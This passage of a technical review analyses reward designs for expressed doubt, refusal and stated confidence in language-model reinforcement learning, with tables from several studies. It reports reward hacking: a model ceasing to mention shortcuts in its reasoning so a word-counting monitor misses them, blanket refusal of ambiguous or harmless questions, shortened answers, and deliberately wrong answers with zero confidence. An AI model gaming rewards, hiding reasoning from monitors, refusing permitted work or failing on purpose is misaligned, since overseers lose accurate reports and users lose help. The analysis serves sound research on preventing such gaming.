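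The figures measure different things. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

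If admitting a shortcut in its reasoning lowers the reward, a model can avoid the loss either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. A reward for expressed doubt creates the same problem wherever admitting a fault lowers the reward and the grader cannot find the fault by itself. Guo and colleagues' reward values avoid this problem for wrong answers, because the answer key exposes the error anyway and a marker of doubt raises the reward by 2. The problem remains when the final answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. In their tellurium example, the model named the right element but the wrong ore. Marking the false claim as doubtful would have lowered the reward from 5 to 3.5, so training discourages doubt in a case where only the model could have reported the fault.

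Conversely, a model under pressure to sound doubtful may express more doubt without getting better at recognising its errors, just as the model in Google's run wrote less about shortcuts without taking fewer of them. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that light pressure on written reasoning can improve performance, while heavy penalties lead to concealment. One precaution is to ask for the marker only beside the final answer and not to score the reasoning. This reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it, because GRPO still adjusts every token of a response, including the reasoning.

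### When refusing pays more than answering

Yao and colleagues deliberately built a value fault into their main experiments. They sorted questions about images into risky, harmless and ambiguous, and trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the values in their simplest reward and in a revised version, which halves them and adds credit for words shared with a reference answer.

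| Question | Simple reward: refuse | Simple reward: answer | Revised: refuse | Revised: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 3.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Ambiguous | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Under the simple reward, refusing an ambiguous question earns 1.5 more than answering it, whatever the image shows. The reference answers for these questions are helpful replies with a short safety note, so a model that maximises the reward would refuse questions the designers wanted it to answer.

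The ambiguous questions also give blanket refusal a larger advantage. One training set had 415 harmless and 234 risky questions. Before small adjustments for length and repetition, a model that could not tell them apart would earn an average reward of 0.12 by refusing everything and −0.12 by answering everything. With 260 ambiguous questions added, these averages rise to 0.72 and about 0.

With the simple reward, the judge found gaming in 42.6% of the two-billion-parameter model's responses in the setting without ambiguous questions and 48.1% in the setting with them. For the four-billion-parameter model, the figures were 33.2% and 39.3%. Increasing the model's size reduced the problem but did not solve it, and at 32 billion parameters the judge still scored 54.9% of the responses lower than those of the same model before reinforcement learning.

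These results do not show that the values of 2.0 and 0.5 caused the increase. When ambiguous questions were included, gaming in the smallest model rose by 5.5 points under the simple reward and still rose by 5.1 points under the revised reward, which gives a higher reward for answering an ambiguous question than for refusing it. The test sets also differed, since the second contained ambiguous questions of its own. The two rewards differed more at four billion parameters, where gaming rose by 6.1 points under the simple reward and 3.3 under the revised one.

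Most of the gaming was present before the data included any ambiguous questions, and a labelling fault probably accounts for part of it. The simple reward does not check the content of an answer. It counts any text without a refusal phrase as answering and subtracts 0.01 for each word, so a six-word platitude about a harmless image earns more than a careful paragraph. The revised reward checks content at least crudely, and it cut gaming in the smallest model from 42.6% to 25.5% on the data without ambiguous questions. A model that cannot tell risky from harmless questions should refuse when more than 33% are risky under the simple values and when more than 36% are under the revised ones. The incentive to refuse therefore hardly changed, so the content check is the likelier reason for the improvement.

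### When saying less pays best

A reward can classify every response correctly and still favour answers that nobody wants. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models to write long answers, using 2,000 prompts with supporting documents and 2,000 without. One of its rewards was 1 if a judge found no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer and 0 otherwise, so it did not penalise answers that left out important information.

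The chance of earning this reward falls steeply as answers get longer. If each factual sentence has a 95% chance of being supported and errors are independent, an answer with 20 such sentences earns the reward 36% of the time, while one with eight earns it 66% of the time and one with three earns it 86% of the time. A model can therefore earn the reward much more often by writing shorter answers, without becoming more accurate.

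For comparison, Wang and colleagues wrote a checklist, or rubric, for each question, listing the points that a good answer must or may cover. One reward used only the share of points covered. A combined reward gave weight 0.5 to full support, 0.4 to the checklist and 0.1 to whether a judge preferred the answer to one from the original model. The table's first three columns of figures are averages over four sets of factual questions. The last two come from CL-bench, a set of tasks based on supplied material, and from a comparison of creative writing against a fixed rival.

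| Model and reward | Fully supported | Checklist covered | Factual sentences | CL-bench solved | Writing preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
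| DeepSeek 8B, untrained | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek 8B, support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek 8B, checklist only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek 8B, combined | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |

Wang and colleagues describe the effect as refusal, but they measured shorter answers with less content and give no rate of outright refusals. The effect was clearest in the DeepSeek model (a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1). After training for support alone, it wrote fewer than half as many factual sentences, covered less than half as much of the checklist, and became much worse at the other two tasks.

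Shorter answers alone could explain much of the apparent gain in reliability. On questions about supplied documents, one judge found 40% of the untrained DeepSeek model's answers fully supported, and the answers had about 16 factual sentences each. After training, the judge found 78% fully supported, and the answers had about eight factual sentences each. If each sentence were only as reliable as before, roughly halving the number of sentences would raise the share of fully supported answers from 40% to about 65%, which is two thirds of the improvement. This calculation is rough because it assumes that errors within an answer are independent, which is unlikely.

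The evidence from Qwen is weaker than it looks from the averages. Most of its fall in checklist coverage comes from biographies written from memory, where coverage dropped from about 39% to about 4%. The drop was about the same under every reward, including the one based only on the checklist, so the reward for support cannot be the reason. Coverage rose slightly on two of the other three question sets.

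### Credit for format on hard problems

Many training schemes give a wrong answer a little credit if it follows the required format. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, analyse what this does to the update. Let the reward be α for a right answer, β for a wrong answer in the right format and γ for anything else. The update then has two parts. One favours reasoning that leads to right answers and has the weight

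(α − β) × P(right)

The other favours reasoning that leads to well-formatted answers, right or wrong, and has the weight

(β − γ) × P(well formatted)

Suppose that α, β and γ are 1, 0.1 and 0, and that 90% of responses are well formatted. On a problem that the model solves 60% of the time, being right has a weight of 0.54 and format has a weight of 0.09. On a problem that it solves 1% of the time, the weight for being right falls to 0.009 while the weight for format stays at 0.09, ten times as large. Making β negative does not by itself prevent this, because the weights depend on the gaps between the three values, not on their signs. With values of 1, −0.5 and −1, format has 30 times the weight of being right on the harder problem.

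Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, but a right answer still earns the most, so the best policy is unchanged. The problem is closer to a training run that fails to reach the optimum. The weights also make the problem look larger than it is once the model has learned the format, because formatting then differs little between lines of reasoning and that part of the update fades. It stays strong where a habit of reasoning makes good formatting more likely, such as giving up early, which leaves room to fill in the answer box before the length limit.

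A model can abstain without solving anything, just as it can produce a well-formatted wrong answer. With values of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the corresponding weights are 2 × P(right) and 1 × P(abstain). If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and abstains 40% of the time, the weight is 0.02 for solving it and 0.4 for abstaining. The designer wants abstention to have the larger weight on a problem the model will never solve, but this is a drawback on one it could have learned.

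Zhou and colleagues derive a correction that divides each part of the reward by the probability of the outcome it favours, so that the weights no longer depend on difficulty. In the format example, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1 on every problem. The correction requires an estimate of P(right), and eight responses are too few to estimate it when the true value is 1%. Applying the correction to abstention would also be a mistake. With values of +1, 0 and −1, the corrected update would push the model towards answering two thirds of the time on every question, whatever its chance of being right, instead of following the break-even rule.

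### Are sparse rewards harder to game?

Yang and colleagues argue, without testing the claim, that sparse rewards are harder to game because they offer fewer degrees of freedom, and that every added component gives the model another way to exploit the reward. The argument needs restating for graded rewards, because most of them are as sparse as binary ones and arrive once, at the end. They add categories instead, and each category has a test that may be wrong and a value that may be badly chosen.

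The argument that binary rewards are hard to game has some force when the answer key is reliable, but only with respect to correctness, which is all these rewards measure. On an open-ended mathematics problem, a model must produce the right answer to earn the reward, and guessing seldom works. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns the reward a quarter of the time. Whether this is gaming depends on the designer's purpose. A guess is legitimate if the aim is to get as many right answers as possible. But if the aim is to get answers that people can rely on, a binary reward has a value fault on every question where the model is unsure, because guessing always earns at least as much as saying "I don't know".

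In these experiments, the number of reward components seems to matter less than whether each one checks the behaviour it is named after, and whether the reward leaves out anything the designer cares about. Wang and colleagues gave a two-valued reward for support at the end, and models exploited it by writing less. Yao and colleagues' simple reward had fewer components than their revised one and led to more gaming at every model size, but adding the reward for naming objects then increased gaming again.

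### Defences against gaming

Penalties for repetition or very short answers rule out only some ways of earning the reward without the intended behaviour. Yao and colleagues' rewards for the refusal task all deducted 0.3 when fewer than 30% of a response's tokens were distinct, but this never affects a short stock refusal. Guo and colleagues' penalty begins after the second marker, so a model can still put one or two on every answer without being penalised. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short answers after the DeepSeek model's responses shrank within a few steps in early runs, but training for support alone still cut the number of its factual sentences by more than half.

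A stronger defence is to pay a bonus only when the final answer is right. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, apply this to clarifying questions. If S is the basic reward for a correct answer, a correct answer after n questions earns

S × (1 + H × (N − n)/(N − 1))

where N is the maximum number of turns, set at 5, and H is a judge's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good the questions. This removes the incentive to ask instead of solving the problem.

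This design does not remove the incentive to ask needless questions. A correct direct answer earns S, while a correct answer after one question earns up to 2S, depending on how the judge rates the question. Chen and colleagues' claim that the design rewards direct answers to clear requests holds only if the judge rates every needless question at exactly 0. If the judge gives 0.5, asking one question earns more on average even when it lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 61%. Subtracting a small amount for each question would be safer, because asking would then increase the expected reward only when it made a correct answer sufficiently more likely.

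In the experiments, accuracy on mathematics dialogues rose from 15.2% to 32.7%, and the trained model asked an average of 1.8 questions. On document editing it asked an average of 1.0, exactly the number at which the bonus peaks. The requests in these tests were ambiguous from the start, so the results provide little evidence about whether the model asks needless questions. The main comparison also lacks a version that gives the bonus regardless of the answer, so it can't measure the effect of making the bonus depend on the answer.

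The same condition cannot protect a reward for expressed doubt. A flag is most useful on a wrong answer, and a bonus that depends on being right would give it nothing there. Schemes that reward flagged errors or abstentions have to pay for responses that contain no right answer. (Rewards for stated confidence have a related weakness, since a model can answer wrongly on purpose and report no confidence.)

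When the reward includes a checklist of required content, leaving something out lowers the reward. On the questions about supplied documents, one judge rated 77% of answers fully supported for the DeepSeek model trained with Wang and colleagues' combined reward, almost the same as with the reward for support alone. But the answers covered 74% of the checklist instead of 47%, with about 14 factual sentences instead of eight. The improvement in support was therefore not just a result of writing less.

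Rewarding only checklist coverage creates the opposite fault. Both models then wrote about 35 factual sentences per answer, and the share of fully supported answers fell below its starting level. The weights in the combined reward also depend on a judgement about how much an unsupported sentence matters compared with a missing point. Because training and testing used the same kind of checklist, the rise in coverage partly reflects how well the models learned the test. The gains on creative writing are better evidence of a real improvement, though they were small for the DeepSeek model.

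Yao and colleagues suggest a check for any of these rewards. For each test question, they compare the responses from before and after reinforcement learning, and have the judge look for gaming in the cases where the reward rose. If gaming is more common in those cases than among all responses, the reward reinforces it. They found this for both the simple and the revised reward at the smallest and largest model sizes, even though the revised reward improved average response quality. The check depends on the quality of the judge, which has to be better than the program that computes the reward and should play no part in training.

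## Rewarding a stated confidence instead of a category

An uncertainty marker lets a model choose between two levels of confidence, and the confidence-based marking used in examinations allows three. With enough levels, the model can state its confidence that the answer is right as a number between 0 and 1. The reward then depends on that number and on whether the answer was right. The main advantage is that nobody has to fix a confidence threshold during training. With the same model, a doctor can ignore every answer with a stated confidence below 0.9, while a quiz player can use them all.

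### From a threshold to a number

Suppose that a user's threshold is t, and that a program withholds any answer whose stated confidence c is below t. A three-level reward for this user could give 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for a withheld one, which puts the break-even confidence at t. If the designer doesn't know t, one option is to average this reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The program shows the answer for thresholds up to c, which contributes c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong. It withholds the answer for thresholds above c, and the average of 2t − 1 over that stretch contributes c − c² either way. The totals are

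right: 2c − c²
wrong: −c²

At a confidence of 0.8, for example, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. If p is the true probability of being right, the expected reward is

2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The model therefore gets the highest average reward by stating c = p, and stating any other confidence lowers that average by the square of the difference between c and p. A model that is right 70% of the time averages a reward of 0.49 if it states 0.7 and 0.40 if it states 1.

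A scoring rule with this property, that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, is called proper. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The averaged reward is the ordinary binary reward minus the Brier score, since for a right answer 1 − (1 − c)² equals 2c − c². Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived it by averaging over thresholds. Damani and colleagues got the same formula by adding a Brier term to the binary reward, and called the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

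The four-level marker reward is a coarse version of the stated-confidence reward. If a model may state only 0.75 or 0.25, the formula gives 0.94 for a right answer at the higher level, 0.44 for a right answer at the lower one, −0.06 for a wrong answer at the lower level and −0.56 for a wrong answer at the higher one. Guo and colleagues ranked plain and flagged answers in the same order, but their break-even confidence is 0.57 instead of 0.5.

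Other averages give other proper rules. If the designer leaves the three values at 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), the scale that He and colleagues started from, high thresholds carry much larger penalties. The average is then c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 99% confidence earns about −3.6 under this logarithmic rule, compared with −0.98 under RLCR's. The logarithmic rule also penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, so a model that cannot judge its chances exactly does better by erring low. For a model that is right 70% of the time, stating 0.9 loses an average of 0.13 compared with stating 0.7, while stating 0.5 loses only 0.05. Under RLCR's rule, either misstatement loses 0.04.

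### RLCR in practice

Damani and colleagues prove that their reward has two properties. Whatever answer the model gives, its average reward is highest when it states the true probability p that the answer is right. If it always states that probability, its average reward is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right. Both properties follow from the formula above. The second holds because the average reward for an answer with honestly stated confidence is p², which increases with p.

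In the experiments, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and then a confidence. The training questions came from HotpotQA, the multi-paragraph question set on which the binary reward had left Qwen2.5-7B overconfident. The table compares RLCR with that binary-trained model and with an alternative that needs more compute, in which a second model of the same size learned to predict whether the binary-trained model's answers were right. "Error" is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. "Ranking" is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

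| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Error | Ranking | Six other datasets: accuracy | Error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward, second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the training task, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. That drop overstates the improvement, because a model can be calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Stating 62% confidence for every question would have given a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of about 0.235. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, so most of the gain came from lowering confidence overall and a smaller part from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The average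 probability that the binary-trained model gave to the words of its answer ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did on HotpotQA (0.72), though not on the other datasets (0.60).

The ranking score of 0.68 on the other datasets is more impressive because Damani and colleagues did not train the model on them, though they acknowledge that its calibration error there is still high. The model's confidences were also sometimes inconsistent. When it gave different answers to the same question on different attempts, its confidences in those answers should have added up to no more than 1. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other datasets.

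The reward mattered more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the binary-trained model the same instruction, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the RLCR model, its error rose only to 0.09, and it wrote fewer than half as many tokens.

Results on mathematics were similar but less clear-cut. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy on three mathematics datasets with an error of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the binary reward. The second-model approach had the same error as RLCR and ranked answers better (0.78 against 0.67). Adding a short stage in which the model imitated 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1 raised RLCR's ranking score to 0.78 as well. But it lowered accuracy on questions outside mathematics from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the untrained model's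 47.8%.

### Behaviourally calibrated training

Wu and colleagues' first method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed to make a model follow a threshold in its prompt. They then had the model state its confidence as a number and applied the threshold afterwards, so the model no longer had to follow the threshold itself.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO, which also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. When the reward is binary, the critic's prediction estimates the chance of being right, and PPO fits it by squared error, which is the Brier score again. They therefore also tested the critic's final estimate as a confidence score. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, whose short factual questions are unlike anything in the training data. Wu and colleagues used a smoothed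 version of the calibration error.

| Model and source of confidence | BeyondAIME: accuracy | Error | Ranking | SimpleQA: accuracy | Error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Binary reward, stated | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | – | – | – |
| Binary reward, critic | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Confidence reward, stated | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
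| GPT-5, stated | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

On mathematics, the small model became better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones than GPT-5, a far stronger solver from 2025, was with its own. The critic did about as well without any confidence reward. This fits the comparison of abstention methods at equal coverage, where a small classifier recovered the same kind of information from models trained with binary rewards. But someone who sees only the model's text can't use the critic's estimate, and would benefit from the confidence the model was trained to state.

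Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to factual questions. The ranking score, which rose from 0.56 to 0.70, partly supports this, but the confidence values do not. The model's calibration error was 0.46 at 6% accuracy, which implies that it stated around 50% confidence on average. Always stating 0% would have left an error of about 0.06. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Wu and colleagues cite as comparable, had errors of 0.31 and 0.45 but got about half the questions right.

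The method can also attach a confidence to each step of a solution, even though the training data show only whether the final answer was right. Wu and colleagues combined the step confidences into one number and applied the reward to it. Multiplying them hid overconfidence. Ten steps at 80% each give a product of 11%, which is reasonable for a wrong solution even if every step was overconfident. Using the lowest step confidence instead gives the model an incentive to find the weakest step. Ranking rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with the product and 0.79 with the minimum, as measured against GPT-5's judgement of the individual steps.

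### Being wrong on purpose

A reward for calibration alone has an obvious flaw. Suppose that the reward is minus the Brier score and that the model has a 0.4 chance of being right. If it answers and honestly states 0.4, it averages

−(0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4²) = −0.24

If the model gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of 0, it earns 0. This deliberate failure is perfectly calibrated, and an honest answer can match its reward only when the model is certain. Adding 1 for a right answer raises the average reward for an honest answer to 0.16 and leaves the reward for deliberate failure at 0, so answering honestly is again the better choice.

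The correctness reward must be large enough to offset any advantage the confidence score gives a wrong answer. At a stated confidence of c, the Brier score gives a wrong answer 1 − 2c more than a right one. This difference is at most 1, so a correctness reward of 1 always offsets it. The logarithmic score gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The wrong answer's advantage grows without limit as c approaches 0, so no fixed correctness reward can always offset it. Damani and colleagues restrict their theorem to bounded scores for this reason.

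Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call the problem confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards resist it. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They state three conditions:

1. Interpretability: f rises with c and g falls, so confidence increases the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.
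2. Proper scoring: for any true probability p, the expected reward is highest at c = p.
3. Best effort: the expected reward of an honest model, pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p), rises with p.

Tan and colleagues show that proper scoring already implies interpretability, so a designer needs to check only two of the three conditions. The third prevents deliberate failure. Without it, an honest model might earn more with a 0.2 chance of being right than with a 0.4 chance. A model with a 0.4 chance could then write nonsense half the time, which lowers its chance to 0.2, and earn more by stating 0.2.

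Under a proper rule, the slope of the honest model's reward is f(p) − g(p). The best-effort condition therefore holds if a right answer earns more than a wrong one at every level of confidence. Because f rises and g falls, checking this near zero confidence is enough.

They also prove that a smooth reward meets the weak form of these conditions exactly when it is a weighted average of three-level rewards over thresholds, with an optional fixed bonus for being right. (The weak form lets the reward stay level where the strict form requires it to rise.) The derivation from thresholds therefore covers every smooth reward that is safe in this sense, and the weights represent how much the designer cares about users with each threshold.

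### What happened on real datasets

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with safe and unsafe rewards. Two of the unsafe rewards add a correctness reward that is too small, so giving up at confidence 0 can earn more than answering honestly. One doubles the Brier term, so an honest answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p² − p on average, and giving up earns more when p is below 0.5. The other uses the logarithmic score at full weight, and giving up earns more when p is below about 0.65.

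The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the modified HotpotQA, the researchers randomly removed two sources from each question, and questions that lost relevant sources are harder. DeepMath and BigMath are collections of mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA modified, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
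| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Logarithmic rule from unscaled thresholds | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 31.7% |

With the Brier score alone, the model learned to get everything wrong. With the doubled Brier term, it lost 16% of its correct answers on the easy HotpotQA questions and 54% on the hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up on questions it was unlikely to get right. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Selective failure is harder to notice than total failure, because overall accuracy could still rise during training if the model improved on easy questions.

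However, the incentive to give up does not reliably predict whether accuracy falls. The doubled Brier term gives a model an incentive to give up on many hard BigMath problems, yet accuracy there barely changed, while on DeepMath it fell to zero at every level of difficulty. Tan and colleagues leave open when training leads a model to give up. They also found that an unbounded score can be made safe in practice. With a weight of about 0.19 on the logarithmic term and a lower limit on the confidence the model could state, accuracy stayed close to its level under the binary reward.

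Safe rewards mostly preserved accuracy, with one exception that Tan and colleagues do not mention in their main discussion. On DeepMath, the logarithmic rule in the table's last row cut accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33% and had a similar effect on harder ones. The rule never rewards failure more than success, so that cannot be the cause. However, it gives little reward for partial progress. A model with a 0.4 chance of being right earns an average of 0.09 under this rule, compared with 0.16 under RLCR's and 0.40 under the binary reward.

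### The best-effort condition for categories

The same test applies to behaviour categories. One can calculate the expected reward of the best available behaviour at each probability p of being right, then check whether it rises with p. The slope at each point is again the reward for being right minus the reward for being wrong for that behaviour. Abstaining gets the same reward in both cases, so its slope is zero.

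With values of +1, 0 and −1, the highest average reward a model can get is 0 when p is below 0.5 and 2p − 1 when p is above it. With Guo and colleagues' final marker values, the highest average reward is 3.5p when p is below the break-even confidence of 0.57 and 7p − 2 when p is above it. The table divides the marker reward by 5 so that every column runs from 0 to 1.

| Chance of being right | Binary | Three-level | Marker | RLCR |
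|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the three-level reward, a model that abstains below the threshold gains nothing by improving its chance of being right from 0.1 to 0.4. This reward meets the best-effort condition only in the weak sense that improvement never lowers what the model earns. Under the marker reward, the model's expected reward increases with every improvement, because a flagged answer still earns more if it is right. Flagging therefore has an advantage over abstaining that the ranking of categories does not show.

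The flat stretch applies to a model that already chooses the best behaviour. During training, a model that still occasionally attempts hard questions receives +1 when it succeeds and can learn from that. The difficulty arises once it stops attempting them. This is consistent with the finding that models kept more accuracy when *BAPO* withheld the abstention reward early in training.

RLCR's column also starts almost flat. Che and colleagues analyse this by giving the correctness reward a weight α alongside the Brier term. For an honest model, the slope of the expected reward is then α − 1 + 2p. At α = 0, the slope is negative for every p below 0.5, so the model gains by getting worse at hard questions. RLCR uses α = 1, so the slope is 2p, which is zero at p = 0 and very small on questions the model almost never gets right. Che and colleagues recommend a weight above 1, which keeps the slope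 positive for every p.

### Reporting confidence on every question

Che and colleagues propose this reward to fix the collapse into total refusal that their error penalty had produced. During training, the model must answer every question and report its confidence in each answer. Abstention happens only in deployment, when a program withholds answers whose confidence is below the chosen threshold.

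A model that rarely answers gets almost no training signal and can get stuck that way. Requiring it to always state a confidence avoids this. When the stated confidence is c and the true probability is p, the Brier term pushes c toward p with a strength of 2(p − c), which is large when c is far from p and fades only as c approaches p. To check that this was what made the difference, Che and colleagues ran a simulation in which the score was constant below the deployment threshold, which removed the signal there. The learned confidence then moved to the threshold, and the results got worse.

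They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with α = 2 on the mixture of mostly hard and some easy questions that had caused the collapse. In three runs, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The coverage figure appears to refer to the questions that the model knew well, which would mean that the program still withheld about a fifth of the answers it should have shown. A single run with the seven-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

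However, Che and colleagues computed the confidence in these runs with a trained linear function of the model's internal state after it had read the question. They attribute the weaker results at the smaller size to this readout, and they did not test confidence stated in words. RLCR and Wu and colleagues' method show that written confidence can be trained to track correctness, but neither study used a mixture designed to cause collapse. Together, these studies do not show that written confidence would work equally well under Che and colleagues' conditions.

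### What should a stated confidence match?

All these methods assume that a stated confidence is an estimate of the chance of being right, which training can make more accurate. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions whether it is mainly such an estimate. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence, without knowing that another step would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which would show it to a fictitious user, or to replace it with "I don't know".

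Stated confidence predicted this later choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. On the ranking scale used above, where 0.5 is chance, the difference averaged 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. The probabilities that models assigned to their answer options showed no such difference on average. The pattern held both for models that reason at length and for those that do not.

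Such a gap can arise even if a model's stated confidence reflects only evidence about the answer. If the model commits whenever its confidence exceeds some cut-off, its confidence will predict the choice almost perfectly and correctness less well. Kumaran tested this explanation on the four models that do not reason at length, by removing from their stated confidence whatever the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice (a median of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49), whereas evidence about the answer should have predicted both. The test assumes that the option probabilities capture most of what the model knows about its answer. This is reasonable for these models but less so for reasoning models, whose stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of the seven cases that allowed a comparison.

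Measurements inside the model supported the same conclusion. A simple classifier used Gemma 4's internal state just after it had answered, before anyone asked it to choose whether to abstain. It predicted that later choice with a score of 0.94, but correctness with a score of only 0.66. Pushing the model's internal state along a direction linked to stated confidence, at the time of the choice, changed how often it abstained.

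If stated confidence mostly reflects readiness to commit to an answer, a program that withholds low-confidence answers largely reproduces the choices the model would have made alone, including its mistakes. But Kumaran did not study models trained with a confidence reward, and stated confidence still predicted correctness better than chance. A reward such as RLCR's scores stated confidence against the answer key, so it should strengthen the link between confidence and correctness, and the rise in ranking from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA suggests that it does. Nobody has repeated Kumaran's test after such training to see how much stated confidence still reflects readiness to commit.

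In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *BAPO*, try to make a model's words match its internal confidence, which they estimate by sampling several responses and measuring how much the responses agree. The main reward depends on how closely this agreement matches the confidence the model states for each sentence. Among responses that match better than average, the training gives extra weight to those for which the model also predicted well how good the match would be. They report that this addition improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning while preserving task accuracy.

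The two targets, correctness and the model's internal confidence, conflict when a model is consistently wrong. If it names the same incorrect city as a country's capital in nine attempts out of ten, a reward for matching its internal confidence would favour stating 90%, while a reward based on correctness would push the stated figure towards 0. The low figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the answer, but the high one reflects the model's internal state more accurately, which matters to a researcher studying whether a model's statements match its beliefs. Measuring how often the model's answers agree also needs no answer key, so it can cover questions that nobody has graded.

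A model rewarded only for matching its stated confidence to its internal confidence could easily score well without being informative. If it always gave the same answer to a given question and stated 100% confidence, the match would be perfect even when the answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues add smaller rewards for accuracy and for confidence that matches correctness, so their training pushes stated confidence towards both internal confidence and correctness. On questions where the model is consistently wrong, the outcome depends on how the rewards are weighted.
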